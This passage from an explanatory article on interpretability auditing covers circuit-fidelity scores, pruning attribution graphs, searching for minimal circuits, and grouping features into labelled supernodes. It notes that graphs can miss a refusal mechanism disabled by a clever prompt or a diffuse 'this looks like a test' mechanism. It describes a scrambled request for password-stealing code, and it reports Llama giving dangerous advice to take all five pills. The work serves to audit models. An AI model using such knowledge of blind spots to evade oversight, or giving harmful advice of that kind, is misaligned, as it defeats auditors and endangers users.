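The completeness score penalizes error nodes less than the replacement score does. It is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. An error node therefore lowers the completeness score only through the nodes it feeds directly, while it also lowers the replacement score through every longer path that passes through those nodes.

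The completeness and replacement scores can differ substantially. Suppose a chain of four features leads to the output, and each feature and the output get 90% of their input from the previous node in the chain and 10% from an error node. Completeness is 0.9, because 90% of the input at every step comes from non-error nodes. The replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, because a path counts only if it avoids error nodes at all five steps.

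In one example, Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer research model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph built with separate transcoders for each layer has scores of 0.78 and 0.37. Completeness alone would make the two graphs look about equally good. The second graph's longer paths probably explain much of the gap in replacement scores, since they give error more chances to enter.

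The same names can also refer to different quantities. According to the glossary in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia's scores for a simplified subgraph count only the features that a user has grouped. A low score there may mean that the user grouped few features, even if the transcoder worked well.

A third measure of fidelity is reconstruction error, which is how much the model's activity differs from the version rebuilt from the trained features. It can rank methods differently from the graph scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports on sparse autoencoders, networks that encode a model's activity as features and then rebuild the activity from them. An autoencoder that learned features for single tokens and whole conversational turns together was slightly worse at reconstructing single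 tokens than one trained only on tokens, with an error of 0.167 against 0.162. But across 300 conversations, it scored higher on completeness and replacement than token features averaged over each turn afterwards.

Both graph scores ignore the direction of each push, so refusals A and B in the earlier example could have the same scores even though the unexplained part decided only refusal B.

The scores also describe the stand-in, so researchers have to check separately whether the original model responds the same way. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs pick out roughly the right connections.

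The researchers also disturbed the stand-in and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. So the graph is more trustworthy about a feature's immediate effects than about its effects many layers later. However, the researchers note that their experiments on particular mechanisms went better than this result suggests.

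### Removing everything outside the circuit

Researchers can also measure fidelity from the model's output. To get a sufficiency score, they disable (ablate) everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. A common test case is indirect object identification, in which a model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers score the model by how strongly it prefers the correct name to the other.

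Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) published a well-known circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. As *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* explains, they called a circuit faithful if its average score was close to the full model's. They also wanted it to be complete, meaning that the circuit and the full model should still behave alike when researchers remove the same parts from both. This is different from the completeness score above. The test can reveal that the circuit is missing a backup mechanism, which would keep the full model working after the circuit had failed.

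When researchers ablate the parts outside a circuit, they must choose what replaces the activity of those parts. They can set it to zero, use its average over many prompts, or copy it from a different prompt. Suppose a part outside the circuit supplies 2 units of input that the circuit needs, whatever names appear in the sentence. Setting that part's activity to zero breaks the circuit, and its score drops sharply. Copying the activity from another sentence preserves the 2 units, so the circuit can score 100%.

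Either score could be the right one to report, depending on the claim. The constant input is irrelevant to a claim about how the model chooses between Mary and John, but it matters to a claim that the circuit can do the task alone. According to Ameisen and colleagues' summary, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed in 2024 that faithfulness scores for published circuits were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method.

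*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that two circuits can share many parts without being equally faithful, presumably because one missing connection can break a mechanism. Comparing a new circuit with a trusted one therefore does not reliably replace ablation tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested six published circuits for how well they preserved the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour was confined to them, and whether they contained unnecessary parts. Circuits built into a model by hand did well, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

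These tests check which parts matter but not what the parts do. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, introduced causal scrubbing, which tests both. Suppose a researcher claims that an attention head's output encodes only the position of the repeated name, not which name it is. The researcher replaces the head's activity with its activity on another sentence, where the names are different but the repeated one is in the same position. If the claim is true, the model should do just as well. The researcher makes every swap the explanation permits, including swaps for all the parts it treats as irrelevant.

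The result is a percentage of loss recovered, where loss is a measure of how bad the model's predictions are:

100 × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model).

L_random is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled so that they no longer match the model's outputs. If L_random is 5, the original model's loss is 1, and the loss after all the swaps is 2, then the explanation recovers 75%. *Causal scrubbing* warns in its appendix that this number isn't very meaningful as a fraction and can be negative or exceed 100%.

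A vague explanation can also score well. If someone claims that every detail of the model matters, their explanation permits no swaps, so the loss doesn't change and it recovers 100%. The percentage is informative only alongside a measure of how much of the model the explanation treats as irrelevant.

### The size of a circuit at a stated fidelity

Almost any circuit becomes more faithful if researchers add enough of the model to it, so the size of a circuit is well defined only for a specified level of faithfulness. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) measures trace size, the number of edges needed to reproduce the full model's output on a single input to within a chosen error. Trace size can be recalculated for different errors.

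MIB, a benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores circuits of many sizes, from a tiny fraction of the model's edges up to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, one score is the area under f(k), and another is the area between f(k) and 1. A larger area is better for the first score, which favours circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the model. A smaller area is better for the second, which favours circuits that match the model, including the parts that make its performance worse. An auditor usually wants a match, because a circuit for refusals that left out everything pushing the model to comply would refuse more reliably than the model does.

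A score that covers circuits of all sizes can fail to show how faithful they are at the sizes people could read. When size is measured as the fraction of the model's edges in the circuit, half of the range from 0 to 1 covers circuits with more than half of the edges, which are too large to count as compressed explanations.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, September 2026) shows how much the fidelity target matters. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small in two ways. The standard model was trained on ordinary text, while the robust model was trained on the same text and also to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its internal representation of each token. Both models then picked the right name in indirect object identification more than 99% of the time.

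To find circuits, Elimadi ranked all 32,491 edges by their estimated effect on 200 sentences and kept the top k. The other edges carried their values from a version of the sentence with the names swapped. With Y as the average preference for the correct name, the faithfulness of a circuit is

F(k) = (Y_circuit − Y_swapped) / (Y_original − Y_swapped).

The table shows the smallest circuit tested that reached each level of faithfulness.

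| Faithfulness required | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% fidelity, the standard model has the smaller subgraph. At 95%, it needs about half of the edges in the whole graph, eight times as many as the robust model. Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit, so the standard model's smaller subgraph at 70% is only a partial explanation. The two models' circuits are the same size at 85%, and the robust model's are smaller above that.

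The counts are approximate because Elimadi tested only certain sizes, most of them about double the last. A figure of 4,000 means that 2,000 edges were too few and 4,000 were enough. Even so, the standard model clearly needed many more edges for a small gain in faithfulness, which rose only from 87% to 91% between 1,000 and 8,000 edges. The advantage of robust training at 90% and 95% also held for three other robust models and for a pair trained on a different collection of text, though in that pair the standard model needed 8,000 edges for 95%. These are small models and a single task, so the exact figures may not carry over to anything larger.

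Adding edges sometimes made a circuit less faithful. The robust model's circuit was 97% faithful with 2,000 edges and 92% with 4,000, perhaps because some of the extra edges worked against the correct answer. A single figure such as "95% at 2,000 edges" therefore makes the result look more stable than it is, because a larger circuit can fall below the same target.

Averaging faithfulness over sizes doesn't settle which model is simpler, because the ranking depends on the scale used for size. Elimadi calculated the area under each curve on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 edge to 2 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The standard model scored higher, 0.87 to 0.60. On a linear scale, the same published values give the robust model an average faithfulness of about 0.96 and the standard model about 0.94.

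Counting features instead of edges gives another comparison. Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of each model and found that 1,196 features were active at the relevant positions in the robust model, against 1,612 in the standard one. By this measure the robust model is 26% simpler. But the feature count doesn't predict the difference in edges between the two models' circuits, which is zero at 85% faithfulness and large at 95%.

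### Averages and rare failures

All of these faithfulness scores are averages over prompts, so they can hide the cases that matter most for safety. Suppose the full model has an equally strong preference on each of 200 prompts. A circuit that recovers 95% of that preference on every prompt has a faithfulness of 95%, and so does a circuit that recovers all of it on 190 prompts and none on the other ten. If those ten are the only prompts containing a phrase that makes the model misbehave, the second circuit omits the mechanism behind the misbehavior, which is what the auditor was looking for.

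Errors can also cancel out. If a circuit overstates the model's preference by 2 units on half the prompts and understates it by 2 units on the rest, its average score matches the model's exactly, even though it is wrong on every prompt. An auditor can catch both problems by checking the score for each prompt and reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

Something similar can happen within a single graph, because the influence calculation weights each candidate output by its probability. A harmful continuation with a probability of 2% has little effect on the scores, however badly the graph explains it. It may even be missing from the graph, because the software from Hanna and colleagues by default traces only the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set already accounts for 95% of the probability. An auditor who is worried about an unlikely answer has to select it explicitly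 as an output to trace.

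## Pruning an attribution graph and counting the loss

An attribution graph lacks part of the model's computation even before anyone prunes it, because the transcoder behind it only approximates the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of their largest transcoders averaged about 11.5% for their 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so graphs of the more capable model start with almost twice the error.

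These errors build up when the replacement model runs on its own, because each layer's features receive activity that already contains the errors of earlier layers, and the transcoder was not trained on such activity. This probably explains much of why the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same top token as the original on only 50% of prompts. To filter out trivial prompts, the researchers sampled text at random and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The match would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. However, the test also leaves out every case in which the original model was wrong, and auditors often want to explain mistakes.

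### Equal outputs from different mechanisms

Fixed error terms can make the outputs match exactly on one prompt without making the mechanisms match. Suppose part of the model computes x², and the transcoder's version computes 2x. On a prompt where the input is 3, the original gives 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so the researchers add a fixed error of 3 to make them agree. If the input then rises to 4, the original gives 16, but the corrected transcoder gives only 11 because the correction is still 3. Both outputs rise, but the transcoder's rises by 2 instead of 7.

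A transcoder that computed 12 − x would leave no error node in the graph for this prompt, since 12 − 3 is also 9, but the graph would falsely imply that raising the input lowers the output. A small error node is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism is right. Ameisen and colleagues likewise note that, in their own method, a transcoder with no error on its training text could still have learned a different function from the model's, and would then fail on unusual inputs.

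The researchers therefore disturbed both models and compared the effects, which diverged over later layers. The sizes of the effects were less reliable than their directions and could be very wrong after many layers. The researchers suspect that freezing the model's internal rescaling causes these errors. Larger transcoders reconstructed the model's activity better, but they did slightly worse on the direction of the effects and clearly worse on their size. An auditor who chose a transcoder only for its low reconstruction error could get a less faithful account of the mechanism.

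### How the algorithm decides what to keep

The pruning algorithm removes nodes first and then edges. It ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, summed over all paths, and keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total. Suppose five nodes have influences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 2.5. The first three add up to 2.0, or 80%, so the algorithm keeps them and drops the other two.

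The node scores in this example add up to more than 1 because a path through three nodes adds to the score of all three. The threshold therefore refers to 80% of the summed node scores, not 80% of what caused the output.

The algorithm then scores the edges between the remaining nodes. An edge's score is the share of its target node's input that it supplies, multiplied by that node's influence on the output. For example, an edge that supplies 30% of the input to a node with an influence of 0.5 scores 0.15, while one that supplies 90% of the input to a node with an influence of 0.05 scores only 0.045. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98% of the total score.

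Some evidence supports ranking nodes by influence. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's influence predicted the change better than its activation or the weight of its direct edge to the output did. The thresholds have no comparable support. The researchers call them arbitrary and say they picked them by hand to preserve the important paths while keeping the graph small enough to interpret.

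Building the full graph can take too much computation for long prompts. Researchers can instead start from the output, trace back from the most influential nodes found so far, and stop after a set number of nodes. They treat every untraced node as error. This saves a lot of computation, but a feature that acts only through untraced nodes never gets a score, so its influence is unknown.

### Four versions of one graph

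Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of a graph for one prompt, in which the model has to finish the acronym of an invented organization, the International Advanced Security Group. The versions differ only in their node threshold. When they calculate completeness for a pruned graph, they count the pruned nodes as error. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

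| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness | Nodes removed since the row above | Completeness lost per node removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | | |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 99 | 0.0004 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 82 | 0.0016 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | 28 | 0.0043 |

Removing the first 99 nodes leaves a reader with over 40% fewer labels to read, for a loss of only 0.04. Compared with this first step, the loss per node is about four times as large in the next step and about eleven times as large in the last. An increase was almost certain, because the algorithm removes the least influential nodes first. The figures show no natural place to stop, and the default stopping point comes after the losses have become substantial.

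At one minute per label, the four graphs would take roughly four hours, two and a quarter hours, 55 minutes and 27 minutes to read. Which one is worth the time depends on the claim. If an auditor wants to show that features for the word "Security" help to produce the letter S, the 27-node graph is enough, provided it contains those features and an intervention confirms their effect. For a claim about most of the computation, a completeness of 0.58 is uncomfortably close to half, and the 137-node graph would be a better choice. The 236-node graph would add 99 more labels and raise completeness by only 0.04.

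None of the four graphs could support a claim that a certain kind of feature is absent, because even in the largest, 13% of the weighted input comes from error nodes and pruned features. An auditor who wants to rule out a kind of feature should search for it before pruning the graph. Software can search the labels of all the active features, but it would miss a feature with a misleading label.

These figures come from one easy prompt, and the curve could look quite different for another. They are also calculations on the graph, not tests of the model. The researchers write that their default settings reduce the "behavior explained" by only 20%. That figure is a drop in a graph score, so it doesn't show that the remaining nodes would reproduce 80% of the behaviour if everything else were switched off. An auditor also can't multiply the 50% match by a completeness of 0.70 to get an overall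 fidelity of 35%, because the match describes a replacement model running without corrections, while the completeness describes one prompt after the corrections.

### Omissions that leave the score unchanged

The completeness score doesn't fall when the graph leaves out something that was never going to be a node.

Attention is the clearest case. In the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph didn't show how the model identified B as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues looked further and found three features that seem to respond to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the team could only guess how they directed the model's attention to "B". The original graph would not help an auditor find out whether the model had recognized the date or relied on some cue in the layout of the options.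 The graph could still score very well, because influence that travels through frozen attention counts as explained.

The same thing happens in a much simpler case. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". Researchers already knew that in small models, an attention head does this by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and promoted "Sally" in the output. The researchers report that in many cases their graphs are "essentially useless" because they omit attention.

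The graph also omits suppressed features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model made up an answer about somebody, an auditor would have to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Because they contribute nothing to the output on that prompt, leaving them out doesn't change the graph's score. For the same reason, the graph would omit a refusal mechanism that a clever prompt had switched off, or a backup mechanism that activates only when the main one fails.

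An auditor who suspects a particular feature can add it to the graph, but there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one that named Michael Jordan and one that named an invented Michael Batkin, and looking at features that were active in at least one of the two. This works well when the auditor already has an idea of what the model might have done differently, but in an open-ended search for problems the auditor often doesn't.

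Pruning can remove a mechanism whose influence is spread across many weak features. Suppose twenty features each supply 4% of the total influence and a hundred others each supply 0.2%. An 80% threshold keeps all of the twenty and none of the hundred. If the hundred all represented some aspect of "this looks like a test", the pruned graph would omit a mechanism with a fifth of the influence, although a single feature with that much influence would have ranked first.

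Larger transcoders may make this more likely because they tend to divide concepts more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. If a concept is spread over more features, each may have less influence and be less likely to survive pruning. The researchers also suspect that their interventions on the selected features capture the mechanisms incompletely, because setting those features to zero often changed the output little and they had to push them to negative values.

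Some failures do show up in the scores. In another example, the researchers asked the model to write a program that steals passwords, with the letters of the request partly scrambled, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had activated the refusal features. An auditor would notice that much error. But the transcoder was trained mostly on normal text, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards often look nothing like it. Average scores on ordinary prompts therefore probably overstate how well the method works on the prompts auditors care about most.

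### Choosing the parts together

The influence ranking scores each node separately. An alternative is to search for a set of parts that works well as a whole. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) treated this search as an optimization problem in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Unlike attribution graphs, their circuits consist of attention heads and MLP layers rather than labelled features, and each circuit covers many examples of a task rather than one prompt.

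For every example, Edge Pruning needs a corrupted version with a different correct answer, such as the same sentence with other names. It gives each edge a mask z between 0 and 1, and the edge then carries the value

z × (value on the original) + (1 − z) × (value on the corrupted version).

When every mask is 1, the model is unchanged. The method freezes the model's weights and trains only the masks. It trains them to bring as many as possible to 0 while keeping the output probabilities close to the original model's. After training, it rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the edges whose masks are 1 form the circuit.

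Suppose one part of a model needs 1 unit of input to work fully, and two edges supply 1 unit each. Removing either edge alone changes nothing, so a method that scores edges by removing them one at a time could discard both and break the circuit. Edge Pruning can close the mask on one edge without changing the output, but not on both, so it should keep one edge and produce a circuit that works but lacks the backup. The influence score for attribution graphs would credit each edge with half of the target's input and might keep both, which suits an auditor who wants to know about backups but not one who wants a small graph.

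Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with two earlier methods, greedy search and attribution patching, on GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification with 30 sentence templates. Greedy search tests edges one by one and removes those with little effect. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once from how steeply the output responds to small changes. All three methods removed 96.6% of the edges. The table gives the divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's when the search used 200 examples, where 0 is a perfect match.

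| Method | Divergence from the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give 0.69, so only Edge Pruning produced a useful circuit at this size. Its advantage was much smaller on easier tasks, such as a version with a single sentence template. Attribution may be good enough for simple behaviour but not when the parts interact more.

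The team also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times larger, on expressions such as "(True and False) or True". The method kept 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges. The resulting circuit evaluated 79.25% of the expressions correctly, against 82% for the full model. Accuracy fell by less than 3 points, but the circuit and the model gave the same answer on only 90% of expressions. If both always answer "True" or "False", then only the model was right on about 6% of all expressions, and only the circuit was right on about 4%. An auditor who wants to explain the model's mistakes should therefore look at agreement rather than accuracy.

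The search for one circuit took about 35 hours on 32 H100 chips. Bhaskar and colleagues removed 99.97% of the edges, but too many remained for a person to interpret. They suggested a role for only one pair of attention heads, which seem to combine an operation with the values on either side of it, and left the rest to future work. They also warn that a circuit can reproduce the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

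*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, a December 2025 paper by Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, applies trained masks to nodes instead of edges. The masks cover whole attention and MLP blocks, individual attention heads, and individual neurons. Removing a block also removes everything inside it. In the researchers' comparison, the method needs about 6 gigabytes of memory, while Edge Pruning needs 33. It also keeps fewer attention heads. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads. The researchers couldn't run Edge Pruning on the pronoun task.

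| Task | Attribution patching | Edge Pruning | Node pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 116 heads, divergence 2.447 | 41 heads, 0.360 | 21 heads, 0.600 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" for a name | 106 heads, 0.148 | | 37 heads, 0.490 |
| Choosing a later year | 113 heads, 0.086 | 74 heads, 0.039 | 28 heads, 0.006 |

On the task about years, node pruning kept the fewest heads and matched the model most closely. On the other two tasks, it also kept the fewest heads, but another method matched the model more closely. The paper's measure of task performance doesn't capture this loss. On indirect object identification, the circuit's average preference for the correct name was 3.20, almost the same as the full model's 3.18.

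Counting only the heads also makes that circuit look smaller than it is. According to the paper's layer-by-layer figures, it contains 21 heads and about 24,600 of the 36,864 neurons inside the MLP layers. The method doesn't identify the connections between the parts it keeps, so an auditor would learn which parts matter for the task but would still have to work out how they interact.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

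Since these methods produce circuits of such different sizes, an auditor might want to know whether an even smaller one exists. GPT-2 Small's graph has 32,491 edges, and the number of possible subsets of those edges is 9,781 digits long. That is too many to try one by one, but algorithms can sometimes find the best option without trying them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) investigates whether that is possible for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, with individual neurons as the parts.

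Many versions of the problem of finding a small circuit are NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows at a manageable rate with the size of the network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. One version is to find a circuit below a given size that gives the same output as the network on one input. The difficulty remains even for networks with few layers. Many versions are also hard to approximate, so no known fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

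The proofs cover the worst case for networks without attention layers. Finding circuits in real models might be easier, and Edge Pruning recovered the exact circuits in two small models that researchers had built from known programs. Adolfi and colleagues think the difficulty shows up in practice, since existing methods often produce conflicting or unfaithful circuits. That evidence is indirect, because a poor method can also fail on an easy problem.

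Given these results, nobody should report that a circuit is the smallest possible, or that a model needs at least a certain number of parts, without some special argument. Comparisons of circuit size between two models also depend on how well the search worked on each. Checking a known circuit on a single input is much easier than finding the smallest one, because an auditor only has to run the circuit and compare its output with the model's. Checking every possible input one by one is infeasible in all but very small models, which also makes universal claims hard to support. Some researchers are working on automated searches that come with proofs, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

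Adolfi and colleagues also describe a more modest, practical goal. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal is known to break it, although other neurons in it may be superfluous. One way to find such a circuit is to add neurons in a fixed order and look for a point where adding one turns failure into success. Such a point must exist because the empty circuit fails and the full network succeeds, and binary search finds one among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. The auditor then knows one neuron that this circuit needs, which can support a presence claim, but the circuit may still be far too large to read.

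### Several circuits for one behaviour

A search can also have more than one good answer. In the example with two interchangeable edges, a circuit with either edge works, and which one Edge Pruning keeps may depend on the random starting values of its masks. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by running the method from 12 random starts on each of three tasks. The circuits were nearly identical in size and faithfulness, but for most pairs, only 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. Two circuits of 1,000 edges each would then share roughly 670 to 820 edges, and each would have 180 to 330 that the other lacks.

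An auditor who had run the search only once would have seen one of these circuits and might have called it the mechanism. An edge that appears in all 12 is more likely to be one the behaviour depends on, though a thirteenth run could still omit it. For a claim that the model doesn't use a connection, the edges that appear in at least one circuit matter more. If a suspicious connection is missing from one circuit but present in another that is just as faithful, its absence from the first is no evidence that the model doesn't use it.

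The pruning algorithm for attribution graphs has no random step, so it always produces the same result from the same graph and threshold. This doesn't show that the explanation is unique, because a different threshold or transcoder could lead to a different explanation with a similar score.

The wording of a task can also change the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit in CodeLlama-13B for expressions that followed an instruction and another, with 1,464 edges, for expressions that followed three solved examples. The circuits shared 653 edges. On the prompts with solved examples, the first circuit got 74.5% right, while the full model got 89.25%. The shared edges suggest a common mechanism, but a description of the first circuit would leave out part of what the model does when the prompt contains solved examples.

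## Grouping features and describing them in words

Pruning still leaves an auditor with dozens or hundreds of features, many of which have similar roles. Someone has to sort them into groups called supernodes, name each one and turn the names into sentences. Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook because a wrong label doesn't make a diagram any harder to read.

### How people draw the boxes

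Ameisen and colleagues give an example of grouping features by hand, using a prompt where a model has to finish the acronym of the invented National Digital Analytics Group. Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different cases and contexts. Only the first letter matters on this prompt, and all three features have positive connections to the same later nodes, so the researchers put them in one box. Their differences might matter on a prompt about digital cameras.

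The researchers grouped features that are active on similar text, promote similar outputs or have similar connections, choosing among these criteria based on the claim they wanted to make rather than a fixed rule. They also tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed. In their graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the box for Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

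When groups are chosen to suit a claim, the finished diagram can look like independent evidence for it. The researchers intervened on whole groups to guard against this, but they chose not to measure the sufficiency of their published diagrams. They also did not measure how well the members of each supernode belong together, and asked readers to judge. Their fidelity scores therefore apply only to the graphs, and an auditor has no comparable score for the diagrams.

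Merging features can also hide effects that cancel out. Suppose a box contains two features, one that adds 3 units to an output and one that subtracts 2, so the arrow from the box shows +1. If another prompt halves the activity of the first feature, the total becomes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, but someone who saw only the diagram might expect +0.5. Ameisen and colleagues try to avoid this by grouping features that push later nodes in the same direction.

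### Automated grouping

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a method that groups features by their behaviour on short test sentences. For the Dallas prompt, a language model proposes concepts such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and writes a test sentence for each, such as "entity: A city in Texas, USA is Dallas". Software then finds the word on which each feature is most active. A feature that peaks on "Texas" is labelled "Texas", and one that peaks on "is", just before "Austin", is labelled "Say (Austin)". Features with the same label form a supernode. For this prompt, the method grouped 39 features into 13 supernodes.

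Across five prompts, the features that the method kept had an average replacement score of 0.54, compared with 0.70 for the graphs they came from. Completeness fell from 0.90 to 0.83. On the two prompts about state capitals, the scores were about 0.57 and 0.83. However, these scores depend almost entirely on which features the method keeps and very little on how it groups them, so sorting the same features into random groups would give nearly the same result. The method also needs test sentences that suit the prompt. When its developer used English sentences for a French prompt, the method found no valid groups.

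Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group units by their causes and effects. They work mainly with individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and combine evidence from many prompts. For each neuron and prompt, their software calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. It then compares every pair of neurons. If a is the similarity of their inputs and c is the similarity of their effects, with negative values counted as zero, the combined similarity on that prompt is the harmonic mean,

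s = 2ac / (a + c).

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", so a is 0.9, but they affect the output differently, so c is only 0.1. An ordinary average would be 0.5, which might be enough to put them in the same group, but the harmonic mean, s, is 0.18. If the neurons have opposite effects, c and s are both set to zero, which helps prevent the cancellation described above. The researchers sorted neurons from prompts about state capitals into 64 groups. With their method, 0.0% of pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with between 10% and 23% for three standard clustering methods. They still had to choose the number of groups by hand.

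One language model names each group by describing what activates it and what it promotes. A second model predicts the measured contributions from that description, which is scored by the correlation between the predictions and the measurements. On eight groups that people had chosen for the Dallas prompt, an expert's descriptions averaged 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs, while the first model's averaged 0.77 and 0.81. The comparison is biased towards the model because the researchers generated 20 of its descriptions for each group and kept the one with the highest score.

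Patel and colleagues use a simpler pipeline, in which GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI language model, sorts the features directly. The model describes each feature from five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the others to groups in batches of 50, and merges, renames or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features, far less than an hour or two of a researcher's time. But the pipeline ignores the graph's edges, so features in the same group may affect quite different parts of the computation.

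The researchers compared their groups with the ones people drew on 15 reference graphs. The last two columns of the table show how often a language model could use a group's description to pick out a feature or passages of text belonging to that group.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Features per group | Feature recognized | Texts recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 67% | 82% |
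| Pipeline, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 81% | 82% |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 48.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 83% | 82% |
| Pipeline, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 93% | 83% |
| Random groups | | | | 22% | 55% |

The full pipeline groups six times as many features as people do, but puts them in an average of only 8.3 boxes. Its diagrams are about the same size as those people make, and each box stands for more than five times as many features on average. Almost two-thirds of the features in the graph still belong to no group.

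Of 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about U.S. states and half about countries, the pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two others, features for the state or country were present but the pipeline failed to group them, and in the last, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct capital less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely.

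This is good evidence that the intermediate step is present. It is weaker evidence that the pipeline would find a mechanism nobody expected, because the intermediate step in these questions is obvious. GPT-5 mini also has access to the prompt and the model's three most likely answers while it groups the features, and it is instructed to keep groups that represent intermediate steps in the reasoning.

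### What label recognition measures

In the first recognition test, a language model receives the description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and must identify the one that belongs to the group. In the second, it receives ten passages and must identify the five that activate features in the group. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 10% on the first test and 50% on the second.

People's groups did worse on the first test, but this doesn't show that people group features badly. The test draws its nine wrong options from ungrouped features in the same graph. People left about 550 features ungrouped, and some of these probably fit one of their labels, which would make the right answer harder to identify. The full pipeline groups many more of the relevant features, so its wrong options may be easier to reject.

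Groups can also score highly while explaining very little. Patel and colleagues applied their pipeline to about 200 addition problems with two- and three-digit numbers and got 1,885 groups. A language model classified the groups' names. About 65% referred to tokens in the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and 29% indicated only that the model under study was about to produce a number. Only 12 of the 1,885 names referred to an arithmetic mechanism. But on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the first recognition test and 70% on the second.

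Suppose the features in a group respond to the digit 4, and the group is labeled "digit 4". The label is accurate, so a language model can easily match it to the right features and passages. But it doesn't explain what the model being studied does with the 4. The score would be just as high if the features had no effect on that model's answer, because neither test changes anything inside the model. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

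### Labels that predict the wrong effect

Interventions test labels more directly. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which the user calls Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's earlier advice ridiculous, says that five pills are left over and that they can't remember which to take next, and asks it to hurry. The model sometimes gives the dangerous advice to take all five at once.

The researchers sorted neurons from about 150 variants of this prompt into 20 labelled groups. They then switched off or doubled each group on the original prompt and sampled 50 responses each time. Without any intervention, 28% of the responses were harmful. The table shows four of the groups.

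| Label | Harmful when switched off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| "Pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "Ridiculous-to-introductory" | 12% | 90% |
| "Medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
| "Safety refusal trigger" | 28% | 66% |

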